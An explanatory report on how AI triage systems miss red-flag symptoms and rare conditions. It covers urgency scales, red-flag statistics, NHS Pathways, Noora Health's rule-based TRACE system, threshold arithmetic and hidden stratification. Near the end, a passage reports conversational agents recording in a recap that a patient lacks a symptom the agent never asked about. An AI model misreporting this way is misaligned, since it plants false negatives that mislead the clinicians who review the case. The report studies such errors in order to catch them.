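# Monitoring AI triage for missed red-flag symptoms and rare conditions

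## What counts as a red flag, a rare condition and a miss in AI triage?

AI triage is software that uses the symptoms a patient reports to assign a level of urgency or a place of care, with or without a clinician's review. Patients encounter it on health websites, in general-purpose chatbots, in the online forms of general practices and in emergency departments. It recommends an action, called a disposition, such as staying at home, booking a routine appointment or going to the emergency department immediately. The most dangerous error is under-triage, a disposition less urgent than the case required, especially when the patient had a warning sign or a rare and serious disease. Over-triage, the opposite error, fills emergency departments and leads to needless tests.

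Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Triage in Primary Care* that online consultation requests to general practices in England rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025. Not all of the online forms used AI.

### What triage decides

Triage determines how soon a patient needs care and where, but it does not establish a diagnosis. Someone with chest pressure may have a heart attack, a clot in the lung or a strained muscle, and the right disposition is the same for all three until somebody has examined the patient. A good outcome also does not show that the assigned urgency was wrong. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) places a patient who arrives unresponsive from low blood sugar in the most urgent category, even though that patient may go home from the emergency department once treated.

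Alamoudi and colleagues distinguish three types of system that are often confused. Symptom checkers advise patients directly, often with no clinician involved. Clinical decision support gives clinicians alerts or risk scores inside the patient record. AI triage uses what the patient reports to recommend how urgently they need care or where they should go, and it can be part of either of the other two. A general chatbot is also doing AI triage when someone asks it whether to go to hospital, because its answer works as a disposition even if nobody designed it to. The distinction matters in practice because a nurse who reads a recommendation can override it, while a person using a chatbot alone has no clinician to catch an error.

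### Two urgency scales

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) has five levels, with level 1 the most urgent, and 94% of US emergency departments use it. A nurse works through four decision points in order:

- **A.** Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, level 1.
- **B.** Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is there severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
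- **C.** How many types of resource will the patient need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids? Two or more give level 3, one gives level 4, none gives level 5.
- **D.** Are the vital signs outside the normal range for the patient's age? If so, the nurse reconsiders the level.

Most of what follows concerns decision point B, where a patient looks stable but has symptoms that suggest a time-sensitive problem. The handbook cites research that found nurses were about 43% accurate at point B and 59% accurate across the whole index, so the human baseline for AI triage is far from perfect.

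Studies of consumer chatbots mostly use four triage levels. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one version from an earlier study: A means monitor at home, B means see a doctor in the next few weeks, C means see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D means go to the emergency department now. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, gives that earlier study's labels as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent and emergency. The letters don't always mean the same thing. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four letters for psychiatric cases, but its B means an assessment within one week.

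The two scales cannot be converted into each other. ESI is used to sort patients who have already arrived at the emergency department, so an under-triaged patient waits too long but has clinicians nearby. The four-level scale is used earlier, to decide whether a person should come in at all.

Calling a triage level "too low" requires a reference standard, which is less exact than it sounds. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to grade their 112 written cases, two clinicians grading the same case agreed 63% of the time on average. For 24 of the 60 cases that Fraile Navarro and colleagues reused, the answer key accepts either of two neighbouring triage levels.

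### Red flags, must-not-miss conditions and rare conditions

A red flag is a symptom or finding that calls for urgent assessment because it may signal a dangerous condition. *Prevalence of non-spinal pathology and red flag diagnoses* (2026), a study of back pain in the US Military Health System, distinguishes the flag from the "red flag condition", which is the disorder behind it. A must-not-miss condition is a disorder, common or rare, in which delay can cause death or lasting harm. The ESI handbook describes high-risk patients in similar terms, as those with a potential threat to "life, limb, sight, or organ".

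Rarity is a separate property that depends on which patients are counted. For triage, the useful denominator is patients who present with a given complaint. Cancer is common in the population, but *Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies* (Notarangelo, Margelli and colleagues, 2025) found that it caused only 0.1% to 1.6% of back pain in the studies reviewed. Cancer is therefore a rare condition in the training data of a system that learns from back-pain patients.

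The three properties overlap without coinciding, and every combination occurs:

| Condition | With a red flag | Without a red flag |
|---|---|---|
| Must-not-miss, common | Heart attack with active chest pain | Sepsis in an older patient who has no fever |
| Must-not-miss, rare | Cauda equina syndrome (compressed nerves at the base of the spine) with loss of bladder control | Spinal tumour with ordinary back pain |
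| Can usually wait, rare | Osteoid osteoma, a benign bone tumour, with pain at night | Small schwannoma, a benign nerve tumour, with ordinary back pain |
| Can usually wait, common | Strained back in a 60-year-old (age over 50 is on many lists) | Strained back in a 30-year-old |

The cases in the right-hand column are difficult because even a thorough check for red flags can't find a patient who has none. The ESI handbook warns that older patients may not have the usual response to an infection because of their age or the drugs they take. Notarangelo and colleagues describe cancer-related back pain as often indistinguishable from benign back pain at first presentation.

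### How well red flags predict

A symptom can be called a red flag without being a good predictor of disease. Researchers have compared the red flags for back pain with scans and long-term follow-up, and mostly found that they predict disease poorly.

*Red flags to screen for malignancy and fracture* (Downie, Williams and colleagues, 2013) found 14 studies of 53 red flags. Eight guidelines together endorsed 26 flags for fracture and 27 for cancer, and no two had the same set for either condition. Guidelines still varied after that. *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care* (2025) cites a 2016 count of 46 different flags across 16 guidelines.

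The value of a flag depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the finding occurs in people with the condition than in people without it. Multiplying the odds before the question by this ratio gives the odds after a positive answer. Downie and colleagues set the chance of a spinal fracture at 1% for a back-pain patient in general practice, or odds of 1 to 99. In one study, age over 64 had a likelihood ratio of 2.5. For a patient over 64, the odds become 2.5 to 99, a probability of about 2.5%, so the patient still almost certainly has no fracture.

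Some flags are much more informative. Prolonged use of corticosteroids raised the probability of fracture to 33%, although the confidence interval runs from 10% to 67%. A history of cancer raised the probability of spinal cancer to 7% in general practice and 33% in the emergency setting, but unexplained weight loss left it below 3%. Combinations tend to be more informative than single flags. Any three of female sex, age over 70, severe trauma and prolonged steroid use raised the probability of fracture to 90%, again with a very wide interval (34% to 99%).

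A decade later, Cochrane's *Use of red flags to screen for vertebral fractures*, which searched for studies up to July 2022, reached much the same conclusion. It judged most flags for fracture not useful and favoured the same few: older age, trauma, steroid use, and bruising or grazes. Much of this evidence comes from single studies with loose definitions, for example of how long someone must take steroids, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. For some conditions, there is little evidence to review. *Red flags for the early detection of spinal infection* began as a systematic review of diagnostic accuracy but became a description of patients because there were too few accuracy studies.

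A system that escalates every patient with a red flag can produce many false alarms. In *Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology*, Henschke, Maher and colleagues (2009) followed 1,172 patients in Sydney with new back pain for a year. Clinicians asked each patient 25 red-flag questions at the first visit. Eleven patients (0.9%) had a serious condition, but 80.4% had at least one flag. Escalating every patient with a flag would have meant escalating about 940 people, or about 86 for every serious case, even if it caught all eleven. The clinicians relied on their judgement instead. According to the news service HealthDay, at the first visit they identified five of the eleven serious cases, missed the other six, and made six false-positive diagnoses.

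Downie and colleagues call it "unwise" to send every patient with a single flag for imaging. However, Notarangelo and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which a cluster of four flags (age over 50, previous cancer, unexplained weight loss, no improvement after a month) caught every cancer case (100% sensitivity) and left 60% of people without cancer unflagged (60% specificity). If missing a cancer is harmful enough, false alarms in the other 40% may be acceptable. But Notarangelo and colleagues treat that figure as indirect evidence, and single flags in their review were much less sensitive. Weight loss was present in about 8% of cancer cases in one study, and urinary retention in about 4% in another. They conclude that red flags are better for ruling cancer in than for ruling it out.

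A check that fires on every red flag is not necessarily safe. It can hide the serious cases among hundreds of others, and the absence of an alert reassures people more than it should. Whoever builds the check has to decide how to weight and combine flags, and that decision has to take the disease into account. A 2% chance of a condition that paralyses within hours may justify escalation when a 2% chance of a stable fracture does not.

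### Three kinds of miss

A red-flag miss is a case in which a red flag was present, or could have been elicited, and the disposition did not reflect it. Given the Sydney numbers, if a service counted every flag listed in any guideline, most of the back-pain patients it sent home would be misses. It therefore has to decide beforehand which flags, or combinations of flags, require a higher triage level. The definition also excludes a patient with a hidden tumour and no red flag, although sending that patient home is under-triage if the reference standard is the eventual outcome.

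A woman has back pain caused by cauda equina syndrome and can no longer pass urine. A triage system can fail her in three ways.

A system can miss a red flag that the patient has stated, as when she writes that she cannot pass urine and still gets a routine appointment. Wording can cause this, since patients rarely use the textbook term, and a system has to treat "feeling pressure in chest" as possible angina. Systems can also miss flags that are stated plainly. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the institution that ran the study, reports that in an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, crisis alerts failed to appear when users described specific plans to harm themselves.

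Or she may mention only the pain, perhaps because she is embarrassed or sees no connection, and the system never asks about her bladder. Much of the published testing cannot reveal this failure. Weilnhammer and colleagues put every fact the decision required into a single message for each case, and they name conversation, where the chatbot must draw out the facts, as the next thing to evaluate. A clinician's note can also omit a red flag, and software that reads only the note cannot detect it. Notarangelo and colleagues cite a study of people who had surgery for spinal metastases, in which referral letters frequently omitted neurological deficits that were present when a clinician assessed the patient.

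In the last case, the system's answer names urinary retention as a possible sign of nerve compression, then advises her to see her doctor this week. The flag was recognised, meaning only that the finding appears in the output text, but the disposition was still too low. In an asthma example from the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health's explanation identified early warning signs of respiratory failure, but its advice was to wait. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the same pattern in the rationales for under-triaged psychiatric emergencies. The chatbots often described severe deterioration, then justified a slower response by citing the absence of active suicidal intent, current violence or another classic marker.

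These three kinds of miss need different repairs. If the system ignored a red flag that the patient reported, it needs better detection. If it never asked about the symptom, it needs a better interview. If it recognised the flag but assigned too low an urgency, it needs a firmer rule that ties findings to urgency. A reviewer can find an ignored flag in the patient's own words and a recognised one in the system's explanation, but when the system never asked, the record looks like a mild case.

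Some misses are also artefacts of the scale. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had chatbots answer four emergency cases in free text, and every answer counted as under-triage had recommended same-day care. The scorers rated this advice C because the scale has no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now". The difference between same-day and immediate care may be fatal for a patient in a severe asthma attack, though it may matter little for others.

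### The arithmetic of a rare error

A hypothetical service handles 100,000 contacts, of which 1,000 are true emergencies. Its AI triage has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%.

| | Flagged as emergency | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True emergencies | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other contacts | 14,850 | 84,150 | 99,000 |
| Total | 15,750 | 84,250 | 100,000 |

The system misses 100 emergencies and raises 14,850 false alarms. About one in 17 or 18 flagged patients has an emergency, so staff who review the flagged cases will spend most of their time on patients without one. They will also see none of the misses, which are all among the 84,250 unflagged cases, at a rate of about one in 843. A clinician who reads unflagged cases at random could go through several hundred without finding a miss, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that there are none.

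Overall accuracy does not show how well a system catches emergencies. The system classifies 85,050 of the 100,000 contacts correctly, or about 85%. A system that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate, because it would be right about the 99,000 contacts that were not emergencies, but it would miss all 1,000 emergencies.

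## How does a triage system check for red-flag symptoms?

The 100 missed emergencies in that hypothetical service all went through some kind of red-flag check without being flagged. Which patients are missed depends a good deal on how the check works. In the oldest design, callers answer fixed questions, starting with those about the most dangerous possibilities. Newer designs give the patient's own words to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and differ mainly in how much of the decision they leave to it.

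### Fixed questions, most dangerous first

NHS Pathways is the software behind NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent medical problems. According to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page on the *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*, the online version of 111 and half of England's ambulance services also use it, and it helps assess more than 15 million calls a year. The call handlers have special training but are not clinicians.

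According to its official description, *How it works*, NHS Pathways divides its questions into modules. Module 0 covers consciousness, breathing, choking and fitting, as well as serious conditions that callers name themselves, such as a heart attack, a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, because they are often right. If an answer is serious enough, the software triggers an ambulance and the questions stop. Otherwise, the handler moves to Module 1, which starts with a map of the body, and follows the pathway for the caller's main or worst symptom. Each answer determines the next question until the call reaches a disposition, ends early or passes to a clinician. Only clinicians can open Module 2, where they check earlier assessments and take over calls that have become too complex.

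This order builds in a safe default, because a caller normally reaches a mild disposition only after answering questions about worse possibilities. In general, longer calls therefore involve less severe symptoms. The order also helps patients who don't think to mention a symptom, since the handler will ask about it if it is on the path.

The system's weak point is the route a caller takes through its questions. NHS Pathways acknowledges that Module 0 rules out only some life-threatening conditions. The woman with cauda equina syndrome is conscious, breathing and not choking, so detecting her condition depends on the questions attached to her main symptom. If she names a misleading symptom as the worst one, she may get the wrong questions. When no symptom stands out, the handler should seek clinical advice. NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device* adds that the system assesses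 only the symptoms presented at the time of the call, so a sign that appears an hour later needs a second call.

The people who maintain a triage system also have to decide which questions to keep. In release 42.2.0, NHS Pathways dropped its COVID-focused questions for patients with a cough, fever, tiredness or a loss of smell or taste, on the grounds that the pathway for their main symptom could assess them safely. Removing questions shortens calls and frees handlers for other callers, but it also gives handlers fewer chances to find a red flag.

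### A language model with a list of danger signs

People who message a health service describe the problem in their own words, often in a single line. Noora Health, a non-profit that supports families in India after a hospital stay, receives more than 50,000 medical queries a month over WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. Its nurses answer the routine ones and refer emergencies for immediate in-person care. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI triage system that Noora Health built to help the nurses. The original version gave an LLM each message with a flat list of danger signs, and asked it to label the message as an emergency or not and explain why. Nurses saw the label and could override it.

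A flat list of symptoms can't account for combinations or circumstances. A fever in a newborn is an emergency, while the same fever in an older child usually is not. Noora Health's clinicians had learned such distinctions through training and experience, but nobody had written them down for the model, so it relied on what it had learned from its training data. The system was also hard to fix. To find out why it had made a mistake, staff had to read its explanation for that message. Any change to the prompt could make the system worse on other messages, so the team had to repeat the whole evaluation each time.

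It is also hard to predict whether a language model will over-triage or under-triage. Noora Health had tuned its original system to catch emergencies and found the number of false alarms a burden, yet the system missed more than four in ten emergencies in a later test. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on the short notes that start a telephone triage call and found mostly over-triage, with the comparison models over-triaging up to 44% of cases in the full dataset. *AcuityBench* (2026) found that models often over-triaged mild cases but still under-triaged a worrying share of true emergencies. Gemini 2.5 Pro under-triaged least but over-triaged a lot, while GPT-5-mini over-triaged least but under-triaged more.

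The order in which facts arrive may cause some of these misses. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models triaging a conversation step by step hold on to the chief complaint, the problem that brought the patient in, and make too little use of what the patient reveals afterwards. The researchers had two models search that later part of each conversation for red flags, including signs of stroke or sepsis, dangerous vital signs and high-risk injuries such as a fall from a great height. Listing the right danger signs in a prompt doesn't help much if the model has already settled on an explanation, such as back pain, before the patient mentions a bladder problem.

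### A language model with structured rules

A structured rule states the conditions under which a symptom counts as an emergency. For example, under Noora Health's rules, burning urination during pregnancy is an emergency only if the woman also has a fever. Noora Health's clinicians wrote out their decision tree as rules of this kind. The simplest way to use the rules was to put them in the prompt in place of the list of danger signs, without changing anything else. The LLM still reads the message, applies the rules and assigns the label.

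Janiszewski and colleagues' system, ALLMTS, constrains the model more tightly, using the commercial guidelines that telephone triage nurses follow. The LLM selects the guideline that fits the call and evaluates that guideline's assessment questions, so the guideline determines the disposition. ALLMTS reached an accuracy of 0.95, against 0.47 for an LLM that received the same kind of note without the guidelines. On one subset of the cases, it over-triaged at most 2%, compared with up to 50% for the comparison models, and its under-triage stayed low. These results come from the system's developer, but the reduction in over-triage is large.

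Adding structure to a triage tool does not always help. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a tool with rule-structured questions and a statistical model under-triaged more often than a plain LLM tool, although the two also used different language models.

When a model using triage rules in its prompt assigns the wrong label, it may have misread the message or misapplied a rule. Its explanation does not reliably show which error occurred.

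### TRACE, where the model reads and the rules decide

In TRACE, Noora Health's current system, an LLM extracts symptoms and patient details from the message, and a separate rule engine assigns the label. The rule engine is an ordinary program that returns the same output for the same input. *LLM-Mediated Smart Tele-Primary Care for Rural Older Adults* (2026) proposes the same division of work for respiratory infections in older people, but TRACE has been in use since June 2026 and its test results are published.

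Suppose a woman in her third trimester writes "bachcha move nahi kar raha", Hindi in Roman letters for "the baby is not moving". TRACE handles the message in four steps:

1. **Translation.** Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, translates the message into English. Noora Health's patients write in seven languages, usually in Roman script, which LLMs handle less well than native script.
2. **Extraction.** The LLM matches the message to a vocabulary that clinicians compiled, which links 745 ways of describing a problem to 184 standard symptoms. This message becomes "reduced fetal movement". "Fits" and "jhatkay" both become "seizure".
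3. **Context.** The system adds what it knows about the patient. Her record gives the type of care she signed up for, which is one of eight categories, and may give her due date and trimester or her baby's age. The LLM also picks up any such details from the message.
4. **Rules.** The rule engine compares the symptoms and the context with 231 rules and labels the message an emergency or not.

Of the 231 rules, 141 are standalone, meaning the symptom is enough on its own. The other 90 are combination rules, which also need another symptom or a particular context. The examples below come from Jagga and colleagues.

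| Type of rule | Who it covers | Symptom | Also required | Emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | Any patient | Seizure | Nothing | Yes |
| Combination | Pregnant patients | Leg pain | Leg swelling and redness | Yes |
| Combination | Patients who have given birth | Leg swelling | Chest pain or trouble breathing | Yes |
| Combination | Pregnant patients | Reduced fetal movement | First trimester | No |
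| Combination | Pregnant patients | Reduced fetal movement | Second or third trimester | Yes |

The woman in the example is in her third trimester, so the last rule applies and TRACE labels her message an emergency. If her record wrongly put her in the first trimester, TRACE would give the same message the opposite label. In either case, TRACE only advises the nurses and doesn't reply to her. The nurses make the final decision with Noora Health's doctors.

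### What the test found

Noora Health tested the designs on 427 real patient queries that the developers had not used to write the prompts. Two of its own clinicians labelled each query independently, and the senior clinician's label was used when they disagreed. By these labels, 147 queries were emergencies. All the designs used the same LLM and translations. In the table below, recall means sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged queries that were true emergencies. The counts are calculated from the published recall and precision.

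| Design | Recall | Precision | Emergencies missed (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with a list of danger signs | 0.565 | 0.654 | about 64 | about 44 |
| LLM with structured rules | 0.837 | 0.586 | about 24 | about 87 |
| TRACE | 0.810 | 0.620 | about 28 | about 73 |

TRACE missed fewer than half as many emergencies as the system it replaced. The confidence intervals for recall do not overlap (0.483 to 0.646 for the old system, 0.741 to 0.871 for TRACE).

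Almost all of that improvement came from the rules. Giving them directly to the LLM raised recall to 0.837, slightly above TRACE's, with an interval of 0.776 to 0.891 that overlaps TRACE's. A difference of about four emergencies in 147 is too small to show which of the two is safer. The separation made the system auditable, because staff can now inspect the translation, the extracted symptoms, the context and the rule behind each label. Clinicians can also change a rule without editing the prompt. For the same reason, Noora Health decided against training a model on its labelled queries, which would have encoded the clinical policy in numbers that no clinician can read or edit. TRACE costs about one and a half times as much per query as the LLM with rules, though both cost less than a tenth of a US cent.

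False alarms also rose, from about 44 to 73. A system can catch more emergencies by flagging more messages, but that explains only part of the gain. TRACE flagged about 65 more queries than the old system. If the old system had flagged another 65 at random from the 300 it had passed over, it would have caught about 14 more emergencies, whereas TRACE caught 36 more. Jagga and colleagues report that F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are, rose from 0.606 to 0.702.

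There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, the clinicians who labelled the queries follow the same in-house protocol that the rules encode, which gives a rule-based system an advantage on this test that it might not have against patients' eventual outcomes. The protocol also leaves room for judgement, as the two clinicians agreed on only 83% of the 769 queries from which the test came. Second, a third of the test queries were emergencies, compared with only 1% of contacts in the hypothetical service. In that service, a system with TRACE's error rates would miss 190 emergencies and raise nearly 26,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 33 would be correct.

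Results for smaller groups are too uncertain to rank the designs. In high-risk pregnancies, recall was 0.91 for TRACE and 0.81 for the LLM with rules. In routine pregnancy care, recall was 0.76 for TRACE and 0.85 for the LLM with rules. The uncertainty intervals overlap in both groups.

### What a rule-based check cannot catch

A rule engine can act only on symptoms that the extraction step passes to it. If the vocabulary has no entry for a problem, the symptom never reaches the rules, however clearly the patient described it. In one validation query, a woman had passed her due date, and the vocabulary had no entry for that. The engine also misses emergencies that nobody wrote a rule for. Noora Health aimed to cover only the emergencies its programme supports, and its clinicians add entries when they find a gap. The check is weakest for rare conditions, because a team that builds its rules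 from past queries will have seen few or no examples of them.

Wrong or missing context is harder to notice, since everything else in the record can look correct. Many of the rules depend on the stage of pregnancy or the age of the baby. If the patient doesn't mention this and her stored record is empty or out of date, the system can identify the symptom correctly but apply the wrong rule. In the test, having the LLM look for context in the message made no measurable difference to recall, possibly because the stored records already held most of what the rules needed. If so, the result may not hold for a service that keeps no records on its users.

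TRACE also does not ask questions. It reads one message at a time, so a symptom the patient leaves out is missing from every later step. Noora Health trains its nurses to ask for missing details, but a nurse has less reason to ask when the message isn't labeled as an emergency.

A conversational triage system can ask patients about red-flag symptoms, but it can also fail to do so properly. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) checks clinical conversations for two such errors. An agent may ask several questions in one turn, so that the patient answers only one, or it may state in a recap that the patient does not have a symptom it never asked about. The second error is worse for anyone who reviews the case later, because the record then contains a clear negative answer that the patient never gave.

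The designs also differ in what happens when nothing matches. TRACE treats a message that triggers no rule as a non-emergency. NHS Pathways sends the handler to a clinician when the caller has no main symptom, and *LLM-Mediated Smart Tele-Primary Care for Rural Older Adults* would have a clinician review any uncertain input. Escalating whatever the system cannot interpret would close some of TRACE's gaps. But many ordinary questions, such as those about diet, contain no symptom, and a service would have to separate them from messages it had failed to understand.

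### A second check that can only raise urgency

Some services add a second check that works independently of the main system. This check can raise the urgency but never lower it, so the final disposition is the more urgent of the two results.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes an AI coaching tool that patients use between therapy sessions. While one LLM talks to the patient, another checks the conversation for signs of distress, self-harm or an unsafe situation. If it finds a serious concern, the system pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the patient's therapist.

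The independent part can also be a fixed rule. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) presents a system for discharged patients in which hard-coded triggers for presentations such as chest pain, severe bleeding or suicidal thoughts send the case straight to a clinician, so the LLM never answers it. The paper claims that this protects patients however they phrase the query. That is hard to believe of any fixed trigger, because Noora Health needed 745 phrasings for 184 symptoms and still found gaps.

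*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes another Indian service, which combines several layers. Explicit rules first look for clearly stated crises. If none applies, a second layer compares the meaning of the message with known symptoms, which helps with indirect or colloquial descriptions. If either layer identifies an emergency, the patient receives a text that experts wrote in advance, so the LLM cannot understate the urgency. Otherwise, the message goes to the LLM, which can still escalate while it writes its answer. On 150 labelled queries, the triage layer caught 86.7% of emergencies.

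The second check should be able to raise urgency but not lower it. Suppose the hypothetical service adds a check that recognises 60% of emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of other contacts, and that its errors are unrelated to the main system's. The check would recover 60 of the 100 emergencies that the main system missed. If it could also lower urgency, it would cancel the correct flags on 360 of the 900 emergencies that the main system caught.

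The 60 recovered emergencies would come with about 4,200 new false alarms, or 70 for each. The second check would probably recover fewer than 60, because two checks often miss the same emergencies. If both depend on the same translation, both will miss a mistranslated symptom. A second LLM may misread the same slang as the first, and no check that reads only the conversation can find a symptom that nobody mentioned. A second check therefore helps most when it uses different information or a different method.

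### Where to set the threshold

The threshold for flagging a suspected emergency is easiest to see in systems that calculate a risk. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* evaluates a tool for US emergency departments that uses age, vital signs, chief complaint and other data from arrival to predict critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission. If the predicted probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends triage level 1 or 2, and the nurse decides whether to follow it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the patients who will deteriorate but also flags more who won't.

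Rules also contain thresholds, spread over many small decisions. For example, Noora Health treats a fever above 38.5°C for 24 hours as an emergency in a high-risk pregnancy. Lowering the limit to 38°C would catch some infections earlier but send more women to hospital unnecessarily.

The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has an emergency. Flagging the patient makes sense when

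*p* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

If a service considers one missed emergency as bad as 50 false alarms, it should flag anyone whose probability of having an emergency exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. If it considers a miss only ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9%. Both thresholds assume that the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of patients with a predicted risk of 2% do have an emergency.

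*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, October 2026), a systematic review and meta-analysis, found that developers often fail to report how their triage systems check for red-flag symptoms. The review covers 27 studies of digital triage, 23 of them conducted only in emergency departments. The meta-analysis pooled four studies of adults that were similar enough to combine. These studies measured how well AI models predicted critical illness or deterioration, using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to chance, and 1 is perfect. The pooled AUC was 0.874, and in each of the four studies the AI model scored higher than conventional triage, by 0.065 to 0.120.

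AUC measures how well a model ranks patients but doesn't set the threshold for flagging them. A model with an excellent AUC will still miss many emergencies if its threshold is too high. Ashour and colleagues therefore also modelled what might happen in 10,000 emergency visits, using only studies that reported errors at a specific threshold or gave enough detail to calculate them. They multiplied each system's sensitivity by the number of patients with critical illness, and its specificity by the number without. If a study did not report how common critical illness was, they assumed a figure, typically between 5% and 10%.

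The result was 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits than with conventional triage. If 5% of patients are critically ill, 12 fewer misses would raise sensitivity by only 2.4 percentage points. Each avoided miss comes with roughly one to ten extra false alarms, depending on how the two ranges pair up. By these figures, the extra false alarms are worth accepting for any service that considers a miss more than ten times as bad as a false alarm.

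The 12 to 38 fewer misses are projections that nobody has observed in a real department. The inputs are also weak. Ashour and colleagues judged six of the review's 14 prediction-model studies to have a high risk of bias and only one a low risk. Most of the AI models in the review use structured hospital data such as vital signs, so the projections are weak evidence about a chatbot that has only a patient's message. For symptom checkers, the review found sensitivity above 90% for urgent or emergency conditions in the studies that reported it, with lower specificity and more over-triage.

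Workload in the model also grows in proportion to the number of errors, so the hundredth false alarm adds no more work than the first. That assumption may be reasonable for a department with staff to spare. In a crowded department, an extra false alarm can delay the next patient, and nurses who see too many may stop taking the flags seriously, which would bring back some of the misses the lower threshold was meant to prevent.

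## Why are rare conditions misclassified, and does it matter if the urgency is right?

A threshold for urgent care is only as reliable as the probabilities used to set it, and those are least reliable for rare conditions. *Common features of rare disease patients in the emergency department* (Pflock, Mücke and colleagues, 2025) defines the limit for a rare disease as five in 10,000 people in the European Union and 200,000 patients in the whole of the United States. There are more than 7,000 rare diseases, and they may affect up to 36 million people in the EU. A busy triage service will therefore see patients with rare diseases regularly, although it may go years without seeing a particular disease.

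An AI triage system may name the wrong disease for a patient with a rare condition, or assign too little urgency. The first error is very common and sometimes unavoidable.

### The rare disease is almost never the likeliest one

Suppose a condition occurs in 1 of 100,000 contacts, and a pattern of symptoms is 50 times as likely in patients who have it as in those who don't. That is a strong clue, about as strong as prolonged steroid use is for a spinal fracture. The odds start at 1 to 99,999 and rise to 50 to 99,999, so a patient with these symptoms has about a 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) chance of having the condition.

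In a million contacts, ten patients have the condition. If five of them show the pattern, along with about 10,000 patients who don't have the condition, then only about 0.05% of patients with the pattern have it. A system that names the most likely diagnosis will in practice never name this one, because the other 99.95% would have to be spread over about 2,000 explanations, each even less likely. For the condition to be more likely than not, the pattern would have to be about 100,000 times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. Some laboratory tests may be that specific, but symptoms rarely are.

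The system's answer is reasonable here. Any one of those 10,005 patients almost certainly has something else, and a single best guess should reflect that.

### Few cases to learn from

A random sample of 10,000 contacts would probably contain no patient with this condition, so a model trained on a service's own records may have no examples to learn from. Language models also learn from textbooks and case reports, but these tend to describe typical patients. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested five open-source models on 145 hospital patients with confirmed rare diseases. The models failed to name about 60% of the diseases, even though the symptoms came from the same clinical notes as the diagnoses. They did better when a patient's symptoms matched the documented profile of the disease, and typically failed when the symptoms were ambiguous or unusual for it. Newer models may do better, but a triage system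 usually has much less information than a hospital note contains.

The published evidence is thin too. Pflock and colleagues' review looked for studies of eight rare diseases in emergency departments. Of 4,732 articles, 18 qualified, most of them describing small groups of 3 to 75 patients, and the review found no studies for two of the diseases. Data preparation can lose more information. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) points out that reducing a patient to a standard list of symptoms and signs leaves out other clues, such as exposures, lifestyle and earlier treatment.

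### Rare subtypes inside a broad label

A label such as "back pain" covers strained muscles as well as compressed nerves. If a system handles the strains well, its average score will look good even if it misses the few patients with compressed nerves. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named this problem hidden stratification. They studied X-rays, but averages can hide the same kind of failure in symptom triage.

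One model in their study detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 91.1% of a less common type that made up 13% of cases. By these figures, about seven of the model's twelve misses were of that type.

More dangerously, a model for detecting collapsed lungs was worse at finding patients still in danger than those doctors had already treated. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the cases in the test set had one. A triage model trained on clinicians' notes could go wrong in the same way if the notes contain details that a doctor added after making the diagnosis.

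Breaking the results down by age or sex may not expose the problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) both note that the patients a system fails may share something nobody recorded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. Experts can label subtypes in advance, but only those they think of. They can also look for a pattern in the errors, which is hard when a subtype is so rare that it produces only one or two. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases automatically, partly separated the patients with and without chest drains but did not usefully separate the cases in a set of bone X-rays.

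### Conditions the system does not cover

Written rules have gaps, and Jagga and colleagues describe one in TRACE, Noora Health's system. A pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure had risen to 167. TRACE correctly identified severe hypertension, but the rule for it covered only women enrolled under high-risk pregnancy, and she was enrolled under general health. TRACE therefore treated her message as a non-emergency.

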